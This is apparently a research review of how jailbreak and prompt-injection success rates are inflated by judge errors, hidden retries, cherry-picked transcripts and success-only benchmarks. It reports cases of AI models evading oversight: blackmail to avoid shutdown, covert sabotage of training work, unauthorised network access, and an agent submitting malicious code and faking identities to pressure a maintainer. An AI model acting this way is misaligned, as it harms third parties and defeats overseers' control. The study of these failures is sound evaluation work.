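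If Llama Guard 3 had the same error rates on a more robust model, where 0.5% of attempts succeed, only 19% of the attempts it kept would be real successes. As developers improve their defences, success-only datasets will therefore contain a larger share of false successes unless the judges improve too.

The mistakes also change what the dataset appears to be about. OpenAI Moderation classifies each reply without the request, and it flagged 32 replies from Llama 3 that phrase matching identified as refusals, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests. At least 14 of the 26 real successes against Llama 3 involved misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews, but a team that filtered with OpenAI Moderation might conclude that the model was mainly vulnerable to requests about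 weapons.

"Real" here means that one person labelled the reply a success. The first author wrote the guideline after a pilot round and treated the labels as a reference point, not as ground truth. Under the guideline, steps towards building a weapon counted as a success even if they would not work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. Another annotator might label some replies differently. The HarmBench classifier's dataset has 33 replies, so three changed labels would move the classifier's precision by nine percentage points. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, and the labels cover one attack in one language.

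Other datasets show the same gap between accuracy and precision. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on data that included 330 replies from GPT-4o mini. None of these replies were explicit refusals, and 73 were successes. The judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but its precision was 64.7%. The best judge, JADES, which breaks each request into sub-questions and scores the answers separately, had an FPR of 3.9% and a precision of about 87%. If 5% of the replies were successes instead of 22%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 55%. That estimate may be too low for a full log, which contains many refusals that are easy to reject. However, JADES had an FPR of 5.8% on Mu's other dataset, which does include refusals.

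A team cannot safely borrow a judge's error rates from someone else's study. The 330 replies come from *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight existing judges on them. One method, which combines phrase matching with Llama Guard, missed all 73 successes, whereas Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of 48 in Wan and colleagues' data. The judge from JailbreakRadar marked 305 of the 330 replies as successes with a precision of 23.6%, so filtering with it would have been hardly better than keeping everything. Error rates also depend on which model applies the scoring guide. GPT-4o mini caught about 26% of real successes with the StrongREJECT guide, while a Qwen model using the same guide caught about 89% in Mu's test.

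Some of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Huang and colleagues require a complete answer to the original request, while Wan and colleagues accept partial help with the most dangerous requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its developers could not reproduce some published success rates, and attributes this partly to the lack of a standard definition.

Some attacks are also more likely than others to fool a judge. Huang and colleagues point to methods that rewrite a request many times, because the request can drift from its original meaning until it is harmless. The model then answers it, and a judge that checks for willingness to answer counts this as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report an extreme case in which they translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic.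 Refusal-phrase matching counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, but a stricter judge counted four. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Of the eight attacks tested, translation ranked first with phrase matching and last with the stricter judge. They had not validated the stricter judge against human labels, but the 31 translations are clearly not successes. A success-only dataset built with phrase matching would contain many such replies.

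### More tries, more false successes

If someone tries a goal many times and keeps any attempt the judge accepts, the judge has many chances to accept a failure by mistake. Suppose the model never does what the attacker wants, the judge has a false positive rate of 0.5%, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false success in K tries is then 1 − 0.995^K, which is 22% for 50 tries and 86% for 392, the number of replies per request in the Generation Exploitation study. With 392 tries per goal, the log would show success on most goals even though every attempt failed.

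Independent errors are close to the worst case. A model often gives similar replies to the same request, and a judge that scores one correctly will probably score the rest correctly. Suppose the judge never wrongly passes a reply for 90% of goals, but does so on 5% of tries for the other 10%. The overall FPR is still 0.5%, but 392 tries now yield a false success on only about 10% of goals. A validation study that checks one reply per goal cannot distinguish errors concentrated in a few goals from independent errors, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects a reply from many.

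They also tested how repeated tries affect the success rate by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, neither phrase matching nor the stricter judge found a success. With 100 replies per request, the attack success rate was 100% under phrase matching and 50% under the stricter judge. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and phrase matching accepts these because they contain no refusal. The stricter judge's result suggests that repeated sampling uncovers real failures, but its 50% probably includes some false successes too, because it also comes from 100 tries per request.

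Picking the highest-scoring reply makes false successes more common. A reply can score highest because it is the most harmful or because the scoring model overrated it, and the largest overrating grows with the number of replies to choose from. If the same model then decides whether the attack succeeded, it will repeat its mistake.

### Selecting with one judge and scoring with another

One remedy is to have one model pick the reply and another decide whether it is a success, as the Generation Exploitation study did. Chouldechova and colleagues compared this with using the final judge for both jobs and found that separating them lowered the attack success rate only modestly.

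This could mean that there were few false successes to remove. It could also mean that both models made the same mistakes, since the study's developers had trained them in the same way, on different samples from the same source. Comparing the two models' ASRs cannot show which explanation is right, so someone would have to read a sample of the selected replies. The developers did find that their judge had accepted replies containing only a special marker, such as the one that ends a text, and they filtered these out.

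Noumi and colleagues calculate how much a second judge could help. In the earlier example, the first judge kept 45 real successes and 285 false ones. Suppose a second judge with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 10% reviews these 330 attempts, and its errors are independent of the first judge's. It keeps about 38 real successes and 28 false ones. This raises the precision from 14% to 57% but loses seven more real successes. If the second judge repeats all of the first one's mistakes, the precision stays at 14%. Noumi and colleagues recommend a second judge that comes from a different provider or uses a different kind of evidence, because two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs.

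*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting an attempt as a confirmed jailbreak only if at least four of five judges rule it harmful. If each judge recognized 90% of real successes and mistook 10% of failures for successes, and the judges erred independently, the panel would keep 92% of real successes and only 0.05% of failures. If all five always made the same mistakes, the panel would be no better than one judge. Whether the errors are independent matters here because the measured success rates are low. On the attacks used against all three of the study's targets, the rate was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. If even 1% of failures were wrongly confirmed, they could account for a good part of the 2.7%.

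### Attacks that worked once

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A success-only dataset records only the runs that succeeded, so even with a perfect judge, its attacks will do worse on average when someone runs them again. This is an example of regression to the mean.

Let p be an attack's chance of success on each run, and suppose p varies between attacks. The chance that a randomly chosen attack succeeds is the average of p, and the chance that it succeeds twice in a row is the average of p². So among attacks that succeeded once, the share that succeed again is

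rerun rate = (average of p²) / (average of p)

Suppose p, an attack's chance of success on each run, follows a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 3, which means that most attacks almost never work and a few work often. The average of p is α/(α + β), or about 3%. After one success, the expected chance of success on the next run is (α + 1)/(α + β + 1), or about 27%. The success is good evidence that the attack is better than most, but the dataset records one success in one try for every attack, which makes the attack look far more reliable than it is.

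The success rate falls less on rerun when the attacks differ more in how likely they are to work. If every attack had a 3% chance of working, each success would be luck, and 3% of the reruns of those successes would work. If 3% of attacks always worked and the rest never did, every rerun of a success would work.

An attack's failed runs also help predict whether it will work again. In the same example, an attack that succeeded after nine failed runs has an expected chance of about 8% on the next run, compared with 27% for an attack that succeeded on its only run. A success-only dataset records both the same way. Requiring a second success helps, but it also selects on the outcome, and attacks that succeed on both of two runs have an expected chance of only 41% on the third. To estimate how well the chosen attacks work, a team needs runs that it didn't use to choose them.

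When Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 successful attacks in their Indirect Prompt Injection Arena benchmark, they tried each one again on the model it had originally worked against. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again at rates of 50% or more, similar to the rates for some of the weakest models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Success on half the reruns is a large drop for attacks that had all succeeded once, but it is about a hundred times the 0.5% success rate of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. If all attacks on that model had been equally likely to succeed, almost none of the reruns would have worked. So the successful attacks were much better than the typical attempt, and many were also lucky. The rate for Opus is uncertain because it comes from 44 attacks with one rerun each. If 22 of them had worked, a 95% interval would run from roughly 35% to 65%. Dziemian and colleagues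 acknowledge that one run per attack may be unreliable and say that several would be better.

Replies to plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, can also vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, with different random seeds and levels of randomness. A judge labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got replies with different labels.

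For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the verdict from all 20 replies 92.5% of the time, but the model consistently refused most requests, and these make up most of the matches. In all four models, the requests that drew more compliance also drew less consistent replies. Keeping only the successes therefore selects the requests for which a single reply is least informative. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers, and a log that keeps only successes might contain just one of the full answers.

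Larsen recommends up to ten samples per request when they cover different levels of randomness. That is a sensible number for finding a model's usual answer but too few for finding rare failures.

Part of the inconsistency comes from the judge. Even with the models' randomness set to zero, between 5% and 12% of requests received more than one label. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in hardware calculations and to noise in the judge's labels. For one of the models, the judge alone caused at least nine of the 81 changes.

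When a rerun fails, the original success may have been false or lucky. To find out which, someone has to judge the original reply again, so the log must contain that reply as well as the prompt. False successes should be removed from the dataset, but a lucky success is still a real failure of the model, and a low success rate may not deter an attacker who can retry.

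## Hidden retries behind final transcripts and published demonstrations

A single saved conversation can hide failures too. Most chat interfaces let a user edit an earlier message, regenerate a reply, or return to an earlier turn and continue differently. Each of these creates a branch, so the session is a tree. The saved transcript is usually one path through that tree, and it reads as if the user had never gone back.

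Suppose an attack takes three turns, and the model complies on 20% of tries at each turn. Someone who sends each message once succeeds with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Someone else regenerates the reply whenever the model refuses, up to a limit of five tries per turn. The chance of at least one compliant reply in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the chance of getting one at all three turns is 0.67³, or 30%. The successful transcripts look the same in both cases, with three messages and three compliant replies.

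Retrying within a conversation also takes far fewer replies than starting again. The attacker would need about 45 straight runs to have a 30% chance of success. Even if they abandoned each run at the first refusal and stopped at the first success, they would use about 47 replies on average, compared with about seven when regenerating.

The effect of retries compounds over long conversations. If a model complies 80% of the time at each of ten turns, a run without retries succeeds 11% of the time. Allowing one retry per turn raises this to 66%.

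These calculations assume that the chance of compliance stays the same from one try to the next. Without regeneration, a refusal stays in the model's context and may make another refusal more likely. Regenerating the reply removes the refusal, so by the third turn the context shows only compliance, which would seldom happen otherwise.

Which figure applies depends on the attacker. A person with a regenerate button, or a program that can send the model any history it likes, has about a 30% chance of success. An attacker who cannot see refusals or rewind the conversation has a chance closer to 0.8%. Some data-collection interfaces build in retries by generating two replies per turn and having the attacker continue from the more harmful one.

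### Rollbacks and reruns in audit tools

Automated audits can also contain hidden retries. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model (the auditor) tests another (the target) by playing the user and simulating the target's surroundings. The auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different message. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) counts one complete audit as one run when it reports how often a target misbehaves. If the auditor rolls back during a run, the reported rate is closer to a best-of-K rate than to a one-shot rate, and K can vary from run to run. An auditor that rolls back more often when the target refuses would also make robust and weak targets look more alike.

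Turn counts give only a rough idea of how often an auditor rolled back and retried. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to investigate a security incident and set its limits in auditor turns. In runs that used all 200 auditor turns, the target took a median of between 146 and 196 turns, depending on the model. An auditor turn without a matching target turn could be a rollback, or the auditor could have been arranging the simulation, and distinguishing the two requires a record of the abandoned branches.

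Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, can rerun a test case that ended in an error, and it keeps the earlier errors in its log. Reruns don't bias the success rate if errors occur at random. But if an agent succeeds in 20% of runs, fails in 40%, and crashes in the other 40% when it was already heading for failure, rerunning the crashed cases until they finish raises the measured success rate from 20% to 33%, because only runs that were heading for failure get another chance.

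### A truncated reply

A demonstration can also leave out the end of a reply. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examined a claim by Yong and colleagues that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The example printed with that claim appeared to show GPT-4 explaining how to make a bomb, but it broke off during the first step.

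Souly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same translated request and printed three complete replies. All three began much like the published excerpt, then suggested planning the device, collecting materials, and assembling, testing and improving it. None contained any useful information about explosives.

Three sample replies aren't enough to calculate a new success rate to compare with the 43%. Souly and colleagues list the earlier study among those that counted any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, and the empty replies pass that test. The 43% may therefore be a fair estimate of how often GPT-4 went along with the request, but it is a poor measure of how often GPT-4 helped.

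The opening of a reply is a particularly bad excerpt to choose because it shows whether the model refuses, but not whether it can give a competent answer. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions.

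The same tests show the effect of retrying with different methods. On GPT-4o, the strongest single jailbreak had an average score of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the highest-scoring jailbreak separately for each request raised the average to 0.95. A gallery of those replies would accurately show what an attacker can get by trying dozens of methods per request, but it would exaggerate how well each method works on its own. All of these results are from 2024 and concern GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so they don't show how current models respond to these attacks.

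### Choosing the scenario

Researchers also select results before any model replies, by choosing which scenario to use. In 2025, Anthropic published a report on "agentic misalignment" in which models from several developers blackmailed a user in a simulated workplace to avoid being shut down. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately designed the scenarios to leave the models few options other than failing at their goal or doing harm.

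Soon afterwards, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI criticised this area of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared work on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers read too many human traits into the animals and relied too heavily on anecdotes, and that AI researchers should learn from this. In one well-known anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or may have made separate signs for two things in view. To tell which, one would need to know what other pairs of signs she made, including those that meant nothing.

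Searching through scenarios raises a similar problem. Suppose researchers write 50 scenarios and run each one 20 times, and the model misbehaves 10% of the time in each. There is an 89% chance that at least one scenario will show misbehaviour in five or more of its 20 runs. If the researchers publish the most striking scenario with its original runs, they will probably report a rate of 25% or higher. New runs of that scenario would bring the estimate back to about 10%.

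New runs cannot correct for real differences between scenarios. If the model misbehaves 60% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 49, rerunning that scenario will give 60% again. That rate is correct for the one scenario, but the average over all 50 is 1.2%.

Lynch and colleagues' 2026 follow-up to the blackmail report is unusually open about how they found their examples. They thought up scenarios, ran them with Petri, read the transcripts and wrote up the most compelling ones as case studies. They also ran each scenario 20 times per model to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. They advise caution about these rates because they were looking for interesting failures and often tailored scenario details to the models they tested.

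In one scenario, the target works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to a training experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20. The other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. The 95% interval for 11 of 20 is about 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

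Those intervals account for random variation between runs but not for the choice of scenario. Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low rate for another model may mean only that they hadn't found a version of the scenario that the model would fail. They rightly don't treat the results as a ranking.

Lynch and colleagues also filtered the transcripts for their main case studies, where they wanted a model that did not mention that it might be in a test. Readers can check the filter's effect only because the paper also reports the runs that failed it. Gemini raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged the work covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so only four of the 20 runs showed the behaviour and passed the filter. The two rates are close enough that the filter probably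 didn't distort the results much, though 20 runs are too few to be sure.

Another case study, in which Claude Opus 4.5 coached a hesitant employee to raise a confidential safety problem outside the company, shows how much a revision can matter. Lynch and colleagues later ran a version with a less active human intermediary and counted only cases where the model itself sent confidential information outside. Opus 4.5 did this in none of 20 runs, although earlier versions had produced higher rates. The researchers had no reliable automatic judge for coaching, so no rate exists for the behaviour in the case study.

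### What one transcript proves

Researchers who publish a striking case can argue that they don't need to report the total number of runs. A single genuine counterexample refutes the claim that a model always stays within its operator's limits, no matter how many other runs went well or how long the search took. Control experiments add little here, because the claim covers every case.

An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows how strong this defence can be. The institute was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. During one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls the behaviour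 "possible, sustained, and new" and says that this alone warrants attention. UK AISI did not need to know how often the behaviour occurs before restricting internet access and adding live monitoring.

Showing that a behaviour is possible can be a weak claim, because replies are partly random and almost any text has some chance of appearing if someone tries often enough. The number of attempts therefore matters even when a transcript is offered only as an existence proof. A transcript that turned up in a hundred runs means more than one that took a hundred million. The UK AISI case is impressive partly because the exercise had only 122 runs and nobody was trying to produce this behaviour.

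The defence does not support claims about frequency. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a success rate is an estimate, and what it estimates depends on the definition of success, the distribution of goals and the conditions of the attack. One transcript is a single case from an unknown distribution. The conditions in this incident were unusual because, besides the open internet and the missing filters, some runs had a faulty task description that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. The agent sometimes misbehaved even with the correct instructions, so the faulty description can't be the whole explanation. UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

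Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%. However, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so the nine cases may provide less evidence than nine independent cases would.

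Finding a suitable denominator can be hard even with plenty of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe.

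In all four cases, Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the real internet. A useful incident rate would divide the four cases by the number of runs in that situation. Dividing by all 481 million transcripts would be meaningless, since most of them showed no sign that the model could reach an outside system. The larger search does support the claim that Anthropic's own records contain no further incidents of this severity, provided the scans would have caught them.

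A single transcript is also poor evidence of what a model typically does. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a company founder asks GPT-5.5 for help with tasks that conceal a suspicious payment from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the misleading notices and deleted the record of the payment. In another, it recognized the problem and refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice and later used the founder's laptop to warn the investors, after he had told it to stop. Someone who published only one of these runs could make any of these behaviors look typical.

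### Replaying the UK AISI incident

UK AISI later turned the Mythos 5 attack into an experiment. It announced the results in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, and a technical report by Järviniemi and colleagues gives the details. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, because the full history becomes too long for the model to read at once. Järviniemi and colleagues made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then had the model continue from there many times, with a simulator that had no internet access supplying the results of its actions.

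They also changed the information given to the model. They removed wording from the summary that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 additions, for a total of 225 per model.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, including all 25 with all 16 additions. If its true rate with all 16 were below about 89%, it would continue in all 25 runs less than 5% of the time. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in three of 25 runs (95% interval about 4% to 30%). "Continuing" includes preparing or attempting a harmful action as well as completing one.

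During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so the original transcript left open the possibility that it had honestly mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident and, in separate runs, stopping to ask the model directly. After about four pieces of information had been added, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the added information made no difference to how often it attacked, so an honest mistake is not a convincing explanation.

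This gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked about harm to a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite saying that the attack would cause harm. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

The 100% rate measures only how often Mythos 5 continued its attack from the point where the replay begins, when it had already chosen its target and planned the attack. The chance that it attacks people during such a test is that rate multiplied by the chance of reaching that point, and 34 of the 43 original runs contained no unsanctioned action.

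To see whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran Mythos 5 five times in each. Together with the original evaluation, this gives four rates for the same model:

| Test of Mythos 5 | What counts | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | Any unsanctioned action | 43 | 21% |
| Replay with 16 additions | Continuing the attack | 25 | 100% |
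| Same replay, told not to attack | Continuing the attack | 25 | 12% |
| 100 new scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 500 | 60% |

The 60% is not a rate for ordinary use either, because every new scenario was a cybersecurity challenge that began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, which gives a model a reason to look for another way in. The 500 runs also cover only 100 scenarios. If all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the 95% interval would be about 50% to 69%, as for a sample of 100.

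On the same scenarios, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less. Using one set of scenarios for all eight makes the comparison fairer, but Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its history in 153 of 200 runs before reaching the turn limit. Those runs are censored, and Järviniemi and colleagues say that its rate could have been higher in longer tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real network.

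Newer Claude models had much lower rates than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The lower rates could therefore come from better behaviour or from better recognition of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim to know which.

The runs without an attack revealed a difference between models that a collection of successful attacks would not have shown. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of 0%. Opus 5.5's reasons for not attacking were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, as were Mythos 5's in the runs where it did not attack. An easier target might therefore raise GPT-5.5's rate but not Opus 5.5's.

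### What a demonstration should disclose

Anyone publishing a demonstration should say how many attempts it took, counting regenerated replies and rollbacks as well as new conversations. For the three-turn attack described earlier, "one success in seven replies, with retries at each turn" would be enough to keep readers from assuming that every turn worked the first time. People who were exploring casually and didn't keep count can give a rough figure or say they don't know, and readers can then treat the case only as evidence that the attack is possible.

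Readers should also know how many scenarios the researchers tried, how often they revised the published one, which models they revised it against, and whether the reported runs came after the last revision. Lynch and colleagues say which models they had in mind, which helps readers know which comparisons to distrust.

Researchers can state in one sentence how they chose an example. Järviniemi and colleagues label several excerpts as cherry-picked for clarity from a small number of random examples that a classifier had flagged. For their catalogue of the model's invalid justifications, they chose excerpts at random from the flagged replies. Cherry-picking gives readers a clear illustration, while random selection gives them a better idea of the usual case, and either is fine if the excerpt is labeled with the method used.

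The full transcript should be available, including the end of each reply and any abandoned branches. Sharing it isn't always safe, because it may contain working attack code or real people's names. For the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers at each organisation analyse unredacted transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions. UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

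## Benchmarks built only from successful attacks

Evaluators can turn a few thousand successful attacks into a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing models. They send each attack to a new model and calculate the attack success rate, the fraction that work. The denominator of this rate includes only attacks that have already worked on at least one model.

### How curators build one

Gray Swan AI has built two of these benchmarks from its public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the older one, Agent Red Teaming (ART). In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. Of their about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded.

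The curators then regraded the successes with a stricter language-model judge, because the contest's judges had passed some attacks that met the rules only technically. In one scenario, the agent was instructed not to speak French, and a participant won by asking it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. The curators told the stricter judge to give a low score in doubtful cases, so it probably also rejected some real but less clear-cut successes.

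The curators sampled up to five of the remaining attacks for each pair of model and scenario, a limit that stops the easiest pairs from filling the benchmark. This gave 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 (22 models × 44 scenarios × 5), so attackers had found enough clear successes for almost every pair.

Finally, the curators ran the attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. One attack per scenario broke the models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks broke most models in nearly all of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* therefore reports a 100% attack success rate. That rate is the share of scenarios broken after many tries, using only attacks that had worked before, whereas more than 96% of attempts in the contest failed.

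To rerun a conversation of several turns, the curators kept it up to the agent's last stretch of messages and let the new model continue from there. The new model therefore starts with another model's earlier replies in its history, and those replies may already partly comply with the attack. Its score measures how often it continues an attack that is under way, which could be higher or lower than the rate at which the same attacker would have succeeded against it from the start.

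The newer benchmark, drawn from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, avoids this because each attacker had only one turn. Dziemian and colleagues do not describe a second judge. They limited the benchmark to nine attacks per pair of model and scenario, which made the models' shares somewhat more even. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for about 19% of all successes in the contest but 13% of the benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.5 accounts for 0.7% of the successes and 1.6% of the benchmark.

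### The Arena's scores before and after selection

| Model | ASR in the contest | ASR on the benchmark | Attacks supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 44 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% | 211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% | 344 |
| Nova 1 Premier | under 8.5% | 51% | 315 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | under 8.5% | 53% | 276 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not in the contest | 16% | 0 |

For the three models with both contest and benchmark figures, selection multiplied the attack success rate by five or six. It also changed the models' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model in the contest, but Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL were more vulnerable on the benchmark.

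The main cause of the higher rates is that the attacks had all succeeded somewhere. Let p be an attack's chance of working on the model it came from, and q its chance on another model. Among attacks that worked on the first model, the expected success rate on the second is

(average of p × q) / (average of p)

If p and q were unrelated, this rate would equal the average of q, and selection would have no effect. The rate rises when attacks that work on one model also tend to work on others.

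For consistency, Dziemian and colleagues also tested each model on the attacks that had already beaten it. This matters most for robust models. Opus's 2.5% score represents about 67 successes. The 44 attacks that had already beaten Opus worked again at least half the time, so they contributed at least 22 of the 67, and without them its score would be about 1.7%. Removing the attacks that had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro would hardly change its 45% score, because attacks that had beaten other models worked on it nearly as often.

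A benchmark score also depends on which models the attacks were found on. Attacks found on seven models outside the Claude, GPT and Grok families make up 70% of the benchmark, and attacks found on weak models seldom work on strong ones. If each of the 13 source models had equal weight, Opus's score would be at least 4.6%. Most of that increase would come from attacks found on Opus itself, so the reweighted score isn't a better estimate of its robustness.

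Gemini's improved rank is harder to explain. In the contest, attackers chose what to try on each model, whereas on the benchmark every model faced the same attacks, except for computer-use attacks that some models could not process. Gemini's failures were also concentrated in computer-use scenarios, where the attack success rate was 16.2%, compared with 8.9% in tool-use scenarios. The benchmark's limit of nine attacks per scenario discards the extra successes from scenarios where a model was especially weak. Neither ranking is simply the correct one, because the contest ranking reflects how these attackers fared with the attacks they chose, while the benchmark ranking reflects resistance to one set of proven attacks.

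The ranking of techniques also changed. Planting fake reasoning steps had the highest success rate in the contest, but on the benchmark it worked 27% of the time, slightly less often than three other strategies, which worked around 30% of the time.

### Transfer between strong and weak models

An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it came from. The 44 attacks that worked on Opus transferred to the other models on 44% to 81% of tries. Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 transferred to Opus 1% to 5% of the time, and none of those from Qwen3 VL did. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same tendency in ART, and adds that models from one developer tend to share weaknesses.

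Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to beat a robust model exploit more fundamental flaws in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but some asymmetry appears whenever one model is harder to break than another. Imagine that people try one pool of attacks on both Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks that beat both are a large share of Opus's few failures and a small share of Gemini's many. Bayes' rule gives the ratio:

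success of Opus's attacks on Gemini / success of Gemini's attacks on Opus = ASR on Gemini / ASR on Opus

With the contest's rates, the right side is 8.5/0.5, or 17. If 60% of the attacks that succeeded against Opus also worked on Gemini, only 3.5% of the attacks that succeeded against Gemini would work on Opus, even if none of the attacks exploited anything fundamental. The 17 is only a rough guide, because people in the real contest wrote attacks for a particular target instead of drawing them from a common pool.

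The high transfer rates are better evidence for shared flaws than the asymmetry is. If success on Opus had no bearing on success elsewhere, attacks that beat Opus would have beaten Gemini about 8.5% of the time and the other models less often. The lowest transfer rate was 44%. With 44 attacks, its 95% interval is about 30% to 59%, still far above 8.5%.

Easy scenarios could account for part of this. Attackers broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and almost any competent attack may do well in those 13. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would distinguish the two explanations. Dziemian and colleagues also note that participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may inflate transfer.

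The attacks are not independent. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks from a single template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A model that resists this template scores better on many items at once, so error bars calculated as if the attacks were independent will be too narrow.

### Models that helped to choose the test

Researchers in language processing encountered this problem before red-teaming contests existed. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked people to write statements that a model would misclassify. The model had to decide whether each statement followed from a short passage, contradicted it or did neither. The test set contained only statements that the model got wrong and whose labels other people had confirmed.

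In the first round, people wrote statements to fool a version of BERT, and about 18% of the statements caused confirmed errors. The test set was made from those statements, so the same model scored 0% on it, while guessing would give 33%. RoBERTa, a stronger model trained on the same data, scored 47.6%. On SNLI, an ordinary test of the same skill, BERT scored 91.3% and RoBERTa 92.6%. Most of the 47.6-point gap therefore reflects which model people had been trying to fool.

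The bias also affects separately trained versions of the selecting model. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models to filter the easy items out of four ordinary test sets, then scored all 18 on what remained. They trained the scored versions separately from the filtering versions, yet almost every model fell in rank when its own filtering version had selected the items, and none rose.

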